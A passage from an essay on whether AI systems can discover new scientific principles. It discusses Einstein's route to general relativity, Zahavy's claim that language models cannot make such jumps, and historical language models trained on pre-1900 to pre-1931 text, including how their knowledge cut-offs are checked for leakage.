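The best-supported proposal is to give models more varied experience. In the Manhattan experiment, the model trained on random routes learned a far better map than those trained on sensible routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same in Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid most bad positions, so their games show little of what happens there. A scientific system trained mainly on successful published experiments could have a similar gap. However, the random-route model had also seen about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route model, so variety may not fully explain its better map.

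Restricting a model, as the Stanford team did, can work when people know what kind of law to expect. A stronger version builds known physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. But nobody knows the right restrictions for an undiscovered law. A developer could train many models with different restrictions and compare them, but choosing by predictive accuracy alone would have favored the models that fit ellipses.

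Zenil favours combining networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and programs. He says the systems that recently solved old mathematical problems already do this. His own test is weak evidence for this approach, for the reasons above. The Schema harness, in which a model writes its theory of an ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, is a better example. An examiner can also read a written theory, change a condition and see what it predicts.

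### Discovery without understanding

Examiners can now measure consistency, predictions under changed conditions and transfer in simulated worlds or games whose true state they know. On an open research problem, they can still measure consistency by asking related questions and calculating how much the answers vary. They can't yet tell whether a system ignores the right details, because scientists often learn which details matter only when they make the discovery. William Farr, for example, thought that height above the Thames mattered in cholera. No one can measure understanding of a whole field either, because no one can list all the questions that such understanding should allow a system to answer.

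A system that fails these tests could still make an important discovery. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without explaining why proteins fold that way. A program that searches through millions of candidates doesn't need to understand the problem if a computer or an experiment can reliably pick out the good ones. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses without knowing the law of gravity.

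A discovery that misses the underlying law leads to fewer other discoveries. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. Someone with only Kepler's ellipses could have adjusted the curve to fit the new observations. Urbain Le Verrier instead used Newton's law of gravity to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

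## Whether a system can invent new principles: the case of general relativity

Le Verrier also found that Mercury's orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's law of gravity, and in 1859 he again proposed an unseen planet as the cause. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. The error was in Newton's law. That law had been accurate enough for Le Verrier to find Neptune, but explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity, general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

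General relativity has become a standard example in the debate about AI and discovery because Einstein seems to have had so little data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that present language models could not have invented the theory.

### Einstein's path from 1907 to 1915

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity covered only observers moving at constant speed in a straight line. It also clashed with Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun's pull reaches the Earth instantly. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that within a small region the effects of gravity are the same as those of acceleration. For example, in a sealed box accelerating through empty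 space, dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth.

The principle explained something that Newton's theory had left as a coincidence. A body's inertial mass *m*ᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass *m*<sub>g</sub> measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. In a gravitational field of strength *g*, the body's acceleration is

*a* = (*m*<sub>g</sub> / *m*ᵢ) *g*.

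All bodies fall at the same rate only if their gravitational and inertial masses are equal. Newton had confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to about one part in a billion, but nobody knew why it held. If gravity and acceleration are the same thing, the two masses have to be equal.

By 1912 Einstein had worked out that gravity should bend light and slow clocks. He then realised he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann pointed him to the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that describes curvature in any coordinates. From it Grossmann derived a simpler tensor very close to the one in the finished theory. But the two men rejected it because they concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law in a weak, constant gravitational field. They had wrongly assumed that such a field would affect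 only time and leave space flat.

Their draft theory of 1913 used more complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and failed for rotating systems. He went back to his earlier requirement that the equations hold in all coordinates, and in November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The papers of 4 and 11 November contained equations that still needed correction. On 18 November he showed that the new theory gave the right orbit for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented the final equations:

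*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Einstein could calculate Mercury's orbit correctly a week before he made the last correction because that correction makes no difference in the empty space around the Sun.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided inference into three kinds, which he illustrated with a bag of beans:

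- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans come from this bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** infers a rule from cases and their results. Every bean taken from this bag so far has been white, so all the beans in it are probably white.
- **Abduction** infers a case that would explain a surprising result. There are white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans, so they probably came from the bag.

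Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, which stretches the word a long way. Le Verrier inferred a case when he proposed Neptune, and an AI system does the same when it suggests that a faulty reagent spoiled an experiment. Einstein invented a rule, and this section is only about that kind of abduction.

Einstein drew a similar scheme in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A curved line jumps from sense experience (E) up to a system of axioms (A). From the axioms, a scientist deduces consequences (S), then checks these against experience. Einstein insisted that no logical path leads from E to A. In these terms, his own route looks like this:

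| Date | Step | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1907 | All bodies fall alike | Induction from experiments |
| 1907 | Gravity and acceleration are locally the same | Abduction |
| 1907–1912 | Gravity bends light and slows clocks | Deduction |
| 1912 | Gravity is the curvature of spacetime | Abduction |
| 1912–1913 | The nearly correct tensor seems to contradict Newton's law | Deduction from a false assumption |
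| 1913 | The draft equations | Abduction, restricted by conservation laws |
| 1915 | The draft fails for Mercury | Deduction, then comparison with observation |
| November 1915 | The equations must hold in all coordinates after all | Abduction, followed by much deduction |

Zahavy treats Einstein's work after 1913 as mainly deduction. But when requirements conflict, logic shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Einstein still had to decide which to give up, and in 1913 he chose badly.

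### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy's case can be set out in five steps:

1. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, so there was hardly any error from which a learning system could have inferred a better one.
2. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. He must therefore have used abduction, and he did it by imagining what a falling or accelerating person would feel.
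4. Language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but they handle words without any physical experience of what the words refer to.
5. They are therefore "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms.

Zahavy still thinks a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity and might even have caught the mistake about static fields.

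### The size of the error in Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers found about 43 arcseconds of turning per century that Newton's theory could not explain. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so this is about a fortieth of the width of the full Moon. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, so the error is about eight parts in a hundred million of the angle it travels.

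General relativity predicts an extra turn on each orbit of

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, or 43 per century.

Zahavy is right that such a small error could not have led anyone to curved spacetime by itself. A system trained to reduce prediction error would have gained almost nothing from a better theory, and adding Vulcan would have seemed an easier way to get the same improvement. But Zahavy underrates how useful the error was, because it was large enough to rule out a wrong theory. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. When he and Michele Besso calculated the orbit using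 the 1913 draft of the theory, they got 18 arcseconds instead of 43.

### Contradictions between theories

Einstein also knew, without relying on measurement, that Newton's gravity and special relativity could not both be right. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such conflicts, much as a program finds bugs in code, but says that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it.

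*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to automate part of the fix. A model would suggest temporary axioms, use algebra software to deduce their consequences, and change the axioms whenever the consequences contradicted each other or the data. These contradictions would guide the model as prediction errors do in ordinary training. No one has built such a system for fundamental physics, though the paper describes related software that searches for high-energy theories matching a given low-energy one.

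Searching for a consistent theory would not have been enough in 1913, because more than one existed. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall alike. It was simpler than Einstein's draft, but it predicted that gravity would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly the wrong way. A machine could have used the 43-arcsecond anomaly in Mercury's orbit to reject Nordström's theory, so contradictions and one small anomaly together were a much stronger signal than Zahavy allows. But the machine would still have needed Einstein's theory, or something close to it, among its candidates.

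### Other routes to the same equations

It's true that nobody can deduce a theory's axioms from the theory itself, but the axioms may follow from different starting points. Richard Feynman and later Stanley Deser started from a field in the flat spacetime of special relativity, of a type that physicists call massless spin-2. Energy is the source of this field. If *h* is the field, *D* a fixed set of operations on it and *T* the energy of matter, the first version of the theory is

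*D*(*h*) = *κT*.

The field also carries energy, so it must itself act as a source, which adds a term *t*₂(*h*) to the right side. That term changes the field's energy, which requires a further correction *t*₃(*h*), and so on without end. Deser showed that the series adds up to Einstein's equations. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) points out that this derivation explains the equations well, but that the idea that gravity is the shape of spacetime enters only as a later reinterpretation.

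*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that a critic named Zheng-Xin raised this alternative in a public reply to Zahavy and called it a largely deductive route. It weakens Zahavy's case less than it seems to, because someone has to propose the spin-2 field, an idea from quantum theory that did not exist in 1907, and because Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

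*A Gravitomagnetic Bootstrap* (2026) starts closer to Einstein's route. It takes his first insight, the equivalence principle, and conjectures that it extends from straight-line acceleration to rotation. Under weak assumptions, it then derives both special and general relativity without using any facts about electricity or light, and uses Mercury's orbit to fix the value of the universal speed *c*. All these routes start with a principle that someone had to propose, but they show that it need not have been the one Einstein chose.

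### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy's claim about physical sensation relies heavily on how Einstein described his own thinking. Einstein said words played no part in it, and he reasoned about falling people and accelerating boxes. This is evidence of how he found the principle, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to find it.

The most important part of the principle also went beyond anything a person could have felt. Einstein applied it to light as well as to falling bodies. Light crosses a room three metres wide in about 10 nanoseconds, and in that time gravity makes it drop by

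½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres,

less than a third of the width of a proton. No one has ever seen or felt light fall across a room. Einstein got there by assuming that the principle held for everything and deducing what followed.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that some abductions need only a good representation, such as a diagram that makes a hidden pattern visible. In Farmer's main example, a model received a figure about gravitational memory, the lasting distortion that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. One good case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but Farmer doesn't offer this one as evidence of general ability. The model also matched two existing structures, though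 Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself have been a match of this kind, between inertial and gravitational mass.

Their counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a constant. They say that classical physics predicted infinite energy from a hot object, and that this contradiction, rather than any data, led Planck to his idea. This history is doubtful, because Planck had detailed measurements of the radiation. He found a formula that fitted them before he found the explanation, and Shalyt and colleagues list that formula among equations that fitted data. So Planck had a much stronger signal than Einstein. His case is still good evidence that such discoveries don't require a body, since no one can feel an energy quantum.

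### Whether language models are incapable of it

Showing that neural networks are structurally incapable of inventing new principles would require either a proof that they cannot perform some necessary operation or a long record of failures by models that had the right information. Zahavy provides neither. He cites 2024 studies of models struggling with arithmetic and the orbit model that predicted well without learning Newton's law, but both concern systems far weaker than today's best.

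He also says that the ARC puzzles require abduction, because the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Leading models now solve most of ARC-AGI-2, so even allowing for practice on similar puzzles, it is hard to argue that they can't do abduction at all. His case then depends on models' lack of physical experience, which is the weakest part of his argument.

Balani and Panda give a different reason for thinking a system can't invent new principles. They argue that a system abandons a rule only when it suffers some physical loss from being wrong, and that a network with fixed connections never does. They cite results in which the spread of a model's output probabilities barely changed while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests that the model was often wrong without becoming less certain, which is a weakness. But software around the model can discard a hypothesis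 whenever a test fails, whether or not the network suffers any loss.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to measure part of the jump directly in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, by testing whether models can drop an obvious answer when the rules exclude it. In the simplest puzzle, the model has to describe a hidden set, given that one object goes in and one comes out. An operation on the set leaves the incoming object where it is, and applying it twice puts everything back. The obvious answer is a set with one object. The researchers then add that the operation must move something and that the set can have at most three members. The only correct answer is now a set of three, where one object stays put and the other two swap places.

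Without the extra rules, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the obvious type of answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they gave the correct one in 159 of 162. Across all 14 models, the excluded answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts. However, two of the models avoided it but still broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 attempts. Many attempts also failed because the models ran out of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit for four models from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

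These results are good evidence that strong models don't just stick to a default. They reveal little about whether models can invent principles, because the researchers supplied the rules. Since those rules allow only one answer, a solver can also find it by working through the possibilities, which is closer to deduction than invention. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein's leap also involved proposing the constraints and the space of possible answers.

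Zahavy's paper also doesn't test his more optimistic claim, that a model could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, tested a more modest skill by giving Claude Opus 4.6 and the algebra program Maple nine problems about modified theories of gravity. For each theory, the model had to work out how small ripples in spacetime and matter behave.

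| Help given to the model | Problems solved, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 5 |
| Three representative examples | 5 |
| Three examples chosen to prevent earlier mistakes | 7 |
| A written description of the method | 3 |

Hell and Thiele judged the model to be about as good as a first-year graduate student. The best result somewhat overstates the model's ability, because they designed the examples used for it after seeing the model fail on the same nine problems, and they ran each problem only once. In one run, the model found the right answer for flat spacetime, rejected it as too trivial, and solved a different problem. Hell and Thiele gave the model every theory in finished form, so the experiment tested whether it could calculate within a theory of gravity and provides no evidence about whether it could derive one.

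Even a successful derivation would be hard to interpret. General relativity is in every large model's training data, so a model given Einstein's assumptions might reproduce the known result instead of working it out.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also tested a range of models, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage". Balani and Panda describe a benchmark by Sun and Saparov on which models did reasonably well in simple invented worlds and much worse in complicated ones. The evidence so far suggests that models can reason abductively, but unreliably, at least when the hypotheses are built from familiar concepts.

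### From explicit laws to opaque prediction

Shalyt and colleagues focus more on what researchers have been building than on what language models can't do. They divide the history of physics into three rough stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. Kepler and others then found equations that fitted the data, and later Newton, Maxwell and Einstein found principles from which such equations follow.

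Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI for physics has moved away from finding explicit laws. Early systems such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy searched for equations in data. The most prominent recent ones, such as AlphaFold for proteins, GraphCast for weather and GNoME for crystals, predict very well without producing a law. The researchers compare these systems to Mayan calendars, which predicted astronomical events without a theory of gravity.

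They also sort discoveries by type. Category A covers new solutions, predictions and devices, Category B covers new equations and laws, and Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They find examples of AI making Category A and B discoveries, but none of Category C.

The historical trend is the weaker part of their argument. They base it on examples they chose, not on a count of publications, and they say that it reflects incentives and is not a general law. Recent successes of language models also complicate the trend, because they include proofs and formulas that people can read. The absence of any Category C discovery is stronger evidence, but people rarely make such discoveries either, and AI systems have been doing advanced research for only a few years.

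Shalyt and colleagues think AI systems lack the ability to ask the right question or invent the right principle. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which are worth years of work. Leading physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues want systems that can keep testing an unpopular hypothesis for a long time, gathering evidence for and against it. Such a system would also need a way to decide when to drop one, since most unpopular hypotheses are wrong.

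### Creativity as compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the best-known opposing account in 2008. Like Zenil, he equated discovery with finding shorter descriptions of the data, and he proposed rewarding a creative system for its rate of progress. On this view, Einstein found a shorter description of the world without any special mechanism, and a machine with enough data and computing power could do the same.

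A common way to make this precise is to choose the theory that minimises

length of the theory + length of the data when described using the theory.

In 1915, given only planetary positions, this rule would probably have favoured a patch to Newton's theory over general relativity. "Turn Mercury's orbit by 43 more arcseconds a century" is a short instruction, and the number takes only six bits. Curved spacetime takes far longer to describe. Adding data on bent starlight and slowed clocks shifts the comparison towards general relativity, which covers them all, while Newton's theory needs a new patch for each. Most of those observations came after 1915, so compression is a better explanation of why physicists kept general relativity than of how Einstein found it.

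Someone who favours compression can reply that the existing theories count as data too. General relativity replaced two kinds of mass with one and removed the conflict between gravity and special relativity. Zahavy answers that this simplicity is visible only afterwards, since Einstein first worked through years of complicated and incorrect equations. This objection is strong against a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but weaker against one that keeps some worse candidates for a while in case they lead to better ones, as many search programs already do.

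The case for scale comes from the Bitter Lesson, the observation that general methods with more data and computing power tend to beat those built on human theories. Shalyt and colleagues accept this where data are plentiful, but doubt that it holds for new fundamental theories, which often start when data are scarce or misinterpreted. No result yet settles the question. Larger models have become much better at mathematics and at finding hidden rules, but that doesn't show that the improvement will extend to new physical principles.

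### World models as a remedy

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a world model that obeys consistent physics and that they can act in. A video generator can show an apple falling because most unsupported objects in its training videos fall. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a system would have to intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift and observing what happens to the objects inside. Zahavy sees an early step towards this in Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates environments a user can control.

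Shalyt and colleagues have a related hope that a single model required to predict both the motions of planets and the bending of light by gravity might have to find one framework for both. They call this a hypothesis, and neither they nor Zahavy report an experiment in which a world model helped a system invent a principle. Better results on games or robot control would not provide that evidence, because the designers already know the rules there.

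A simulator could also lead a system to the wrong physics. One built on Newton's laws would show objects falling alike in a lift at rest on Earth and in one accelerating through space, so a system could notice the similarity. But if the simulator treated gravity as a force that acts only on mass, a beam of light would bend in the accelerating lift and travel straight in the lift on Earth. The system would then have good reason to reject the equivalence principle, even though the principle is correct. A simulator trained on ordinary video would do no better, because gravity's bending of light is far too small to appear in it.

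A simulator could still help a system come up with hypotheses, as long as the system tested them against the real world. To find out whether a simulator helps a system invent new principles, researchers would have to keep general relativity out of both the simulator and the model's training text, as in Demis Hassabis's proposed test with a 1911 cut-off.

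## Testing rediscovery with models that know only the past

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and thinks it will probably arrive after 2030.

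Modern models can recite general relativity, so a correct derivation is little evidence that they could have discovered it. A historical model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen cut-off date. If that date is earlier than the theory, the model cannot recite it. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 is no substitute because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

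The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training text could include it. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the right equations, but it would not have to come up with the equivalence principle, the jump that Tom Zahavy stresses most. Zahavy accepts that a model might manage the rest, so a pass would not refute him. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test his claim more directly.

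In another way the test is too hard. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Elon Musk objected to it as a test of AGI, because Einstein was exceptional among humans and a machine that matched him would be superintelligent. That objection is fair if the test is used to define AGI. It matters less for Nobel-level discovery, which requires exceptional work anyway, but even there general relativity may be too high a standard. Einstein won his Nobel Prize especially for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He published that explanation in 1905, and a historical model with a slightly earlier cut-off could try to rediscover it.

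### The Einstein Test as a procedure

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a more general procedure, which they call the Einstein Test. It works with any major discovery in the history of science:

1. The developers give the testing team their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It collects the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system trains on this collection and can consult it during the test.
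3. The testing team describes the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced, without hinting at the solution.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was not possible, the system may design another, and the experts have to get it done.
5. The test ends when the system announces that it has succeeded, admits that it can't, or insists on an answer that is wrong. To pass, its solution must be formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

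The target in step 2 is chosen in secret because a developer who knew it could build part of the answer into the system, as the Stanford team did with its Newtonian orbit model.

Step 4 would let the system learn facts that nobody had recorded, but it would be expensive. The experts could save money by simulating the old experiments, but they would have to limit the simulation to the precision of the period's instruments. Otherwise the system could discover general relativity by asking for a measurement that no one could make until decades later.

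The Einstein Test's rule about wrong answers is too strict. Einstein himself would have failed the test with his draft theory of 1913. It would be fairer to let a system revise its answer within a fixed budget of time and experiments, and to report how many revisions it made. The test's five proposers do not specify the budget or the number of breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce.

### The historical models built so far

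Nobody has run the full procedure, but several groups have trained historical models. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is the most direct attempt at rediscovery. Hla trained its 3.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He reported partial success at rediscovering later findings, though he had doubts about these results. Modern language models contributed to the later stages of training and could have passed on ideas from after 1900. They also judged the answers and could have read too much into vague ones.

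Hla also trained a version with a slightly later cut-off on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers. Hla's *GPT-1905* says that the training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. The model is therefore suitable for testing whether AI can rediscover what Einstein found in 1905.

The largest of these models is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. This cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, but the team suggests testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

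Levine and colleagues instead report results on prediction and programming. They showed historical models a few short programs in Python, a programming language invented about 60 years after the cut-off, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real but very small generalisation to something absent from the training text.

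*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a third model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. Its developers trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They took more care than the other developers when training it to answer questions. This training usually uses conversations written by people or modern models, which could bring in modern ideas. Talkie's developers started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference books, but later used Anthropic's Claude to rate Talkie's answers and hold conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie tended to answer in the style of an internet list.

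Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on answers in which every word, apart from basic words such as "the", had to come from a source text written before 1913. A modern model still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked. TypewriterLM's answers beat GPT-1900's in 46.5% of paired comparisons, although TypewriterLM has twice as many parameters. Strict control over modern influence may therefore have made it slightly less capable.

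### Too little old text

The more serious problem is that all these models are weak. One test Luo and colleagues used is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Score on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
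| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. If these models fail to derive general relativity, we can't infer from that whether language models in general could do it.

The scores partly reflect an unfair comparison, because the questions use modern language. When Luo and colleagues had the questions on a test of everyday common sense rewritten in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 14, so unfamiliar language accounts for much of the gap, at least on that test.

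The rest probably comes from the quantity and quality of the text. Computers transcribe old books from scanned pages and make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

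The team planned to release a larger Talkie, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, in summer 2026. It thought it could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a big improvement, but the model would still be far less capable than the systems that now solve research problems in mathematics, and the supply of old text is finite.

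For general relativity, language is a further difficulty. Talkie and TypewriterLM trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and most of the physicists he argued with published in German. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita set out the mathematics of tensors in a 1901 article in French. A model that can't read these papers lacks some of what physicists knew in 1911. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, though its library books also include some science.

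### Checking that the cut-off holds

A historical model is useful only if its training data includes nothing from after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues' own results show that later information got into Talkie, although they describe such models as free of contamination "by construction". An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. The current version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

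One way to check a cut-off is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. A language model gives a probability *P* to any piece of text, and its surprise is

bits per byte = −log₂ *P* / length of the text in bytes.

A model trained only on old text should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events. This can be measured as surprise, in bits per byte. For example, a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ has a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues tested the model Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Its surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that historical models' surprise rose around their cut-off dates, while a modern model's stayed nearly flat.

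The second check is to ask the models about the events directly. Talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The second figures understate the leakage, because a weak model fails to recall most of its training text, leaked or not. Dividing each model's second figure by its first gives a rough estimate of the share of later events it would get right with perfect recall, which is 1.7% for Talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. A larger model with better recall could therefore leak more from the same text.

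Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in library records. The records sometimes date a journal or series by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for an old book. This error is especially serious for the test Hassabis proposed, because scientists publish in long-running series like these. The *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* began in 1665, and in 1920 it published the eclipse measurements that made general relativity famous. One misdated volume could reveal the theory to a model without changing its answers about wars and presidents.

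Measuring surprise can miss even large errors. Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical Chinese books that were supposed to date from before 1840. The first attempt went badly wrong because a program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu trained a new model after a thorough clean-up and divided its surprise by that of a modern model, to allow for some passages being harder than others. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For ordinary modern models, it hardly differed between the two periods.

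But the rise was gradual and began decades before 1840. The ratio rose from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The court records that dominate the training text for this period stop in 1820. Liu also compared two smaller models, only one of which was trained on later court records, and their results diverged starting in the 1820s, when those records begin. The method therefore measures which sources a model was trained on, not the exact year its knowledge ends. A separate search of the books found at least four written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed them. A judge should therefore ask for a search of the training text, using words and names that the developers did not use when they cleaned it.

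### Disguising known discoveries

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by using a modern model and disguising the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field, then ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This method can test even the strongest models, but it works only if the model doesn't recognise the discovery.

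*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of rival explanations, three from history and two invented. The model had to say which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. To measure the effect of disguising the terms, the researchers used their real names in one version and arbitrary names in another. Guessing would score 50%.

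| Pair of explanations | Real names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |
| All trials | 87% | 48% |

For quasicrystals, the model had probably been remembering the history. But memory can't explain why its score also fell on the invented pairs, which it could not have read about. Changing the names must also have removed information that is useful for reasoning, since a chemist would also do worse if every substance had a random label. With only 12 trials for each pair, the individual scores are also very uncertain.

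The disguise failed to hide relativity, apparently because the model could recognise the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> whatever the letters stood for. A famous theory is hard to hide from a modern model without also hiding its mathematics, which may leave too little to reason about. Disguises are more useful for obscure discoveries, or for checking whether a model's success depends on familiar names. Hidden-law worlds avoid the problem because they have no history for the model to remember.

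### How much of the answer is in the question

Even a perfect historical model needs a prompt, and the prompt can contain most of the discovery. Consider this one:

> A physicist in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Suppose this is true for experiments with light as well as with falling objects. What must happen to starlight that passes close to the Sun, and what does this suggest about the geometry of space and time?

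It sounds like an open question, but it gives away four of Einstein's ideas.

| Words in the prompt | What they give away |
|---|---|
| "cannot tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating" | The equivalence principle of 1907 |
| "for light as well as for falling objects" | The decision to apply the principle to all of physics |
| "starlight that passes close to the Sun" | Where to look for an effect that astronomers could measure |
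| "the geometry of space and time" | The idea of 1912 that gravity is curvature |

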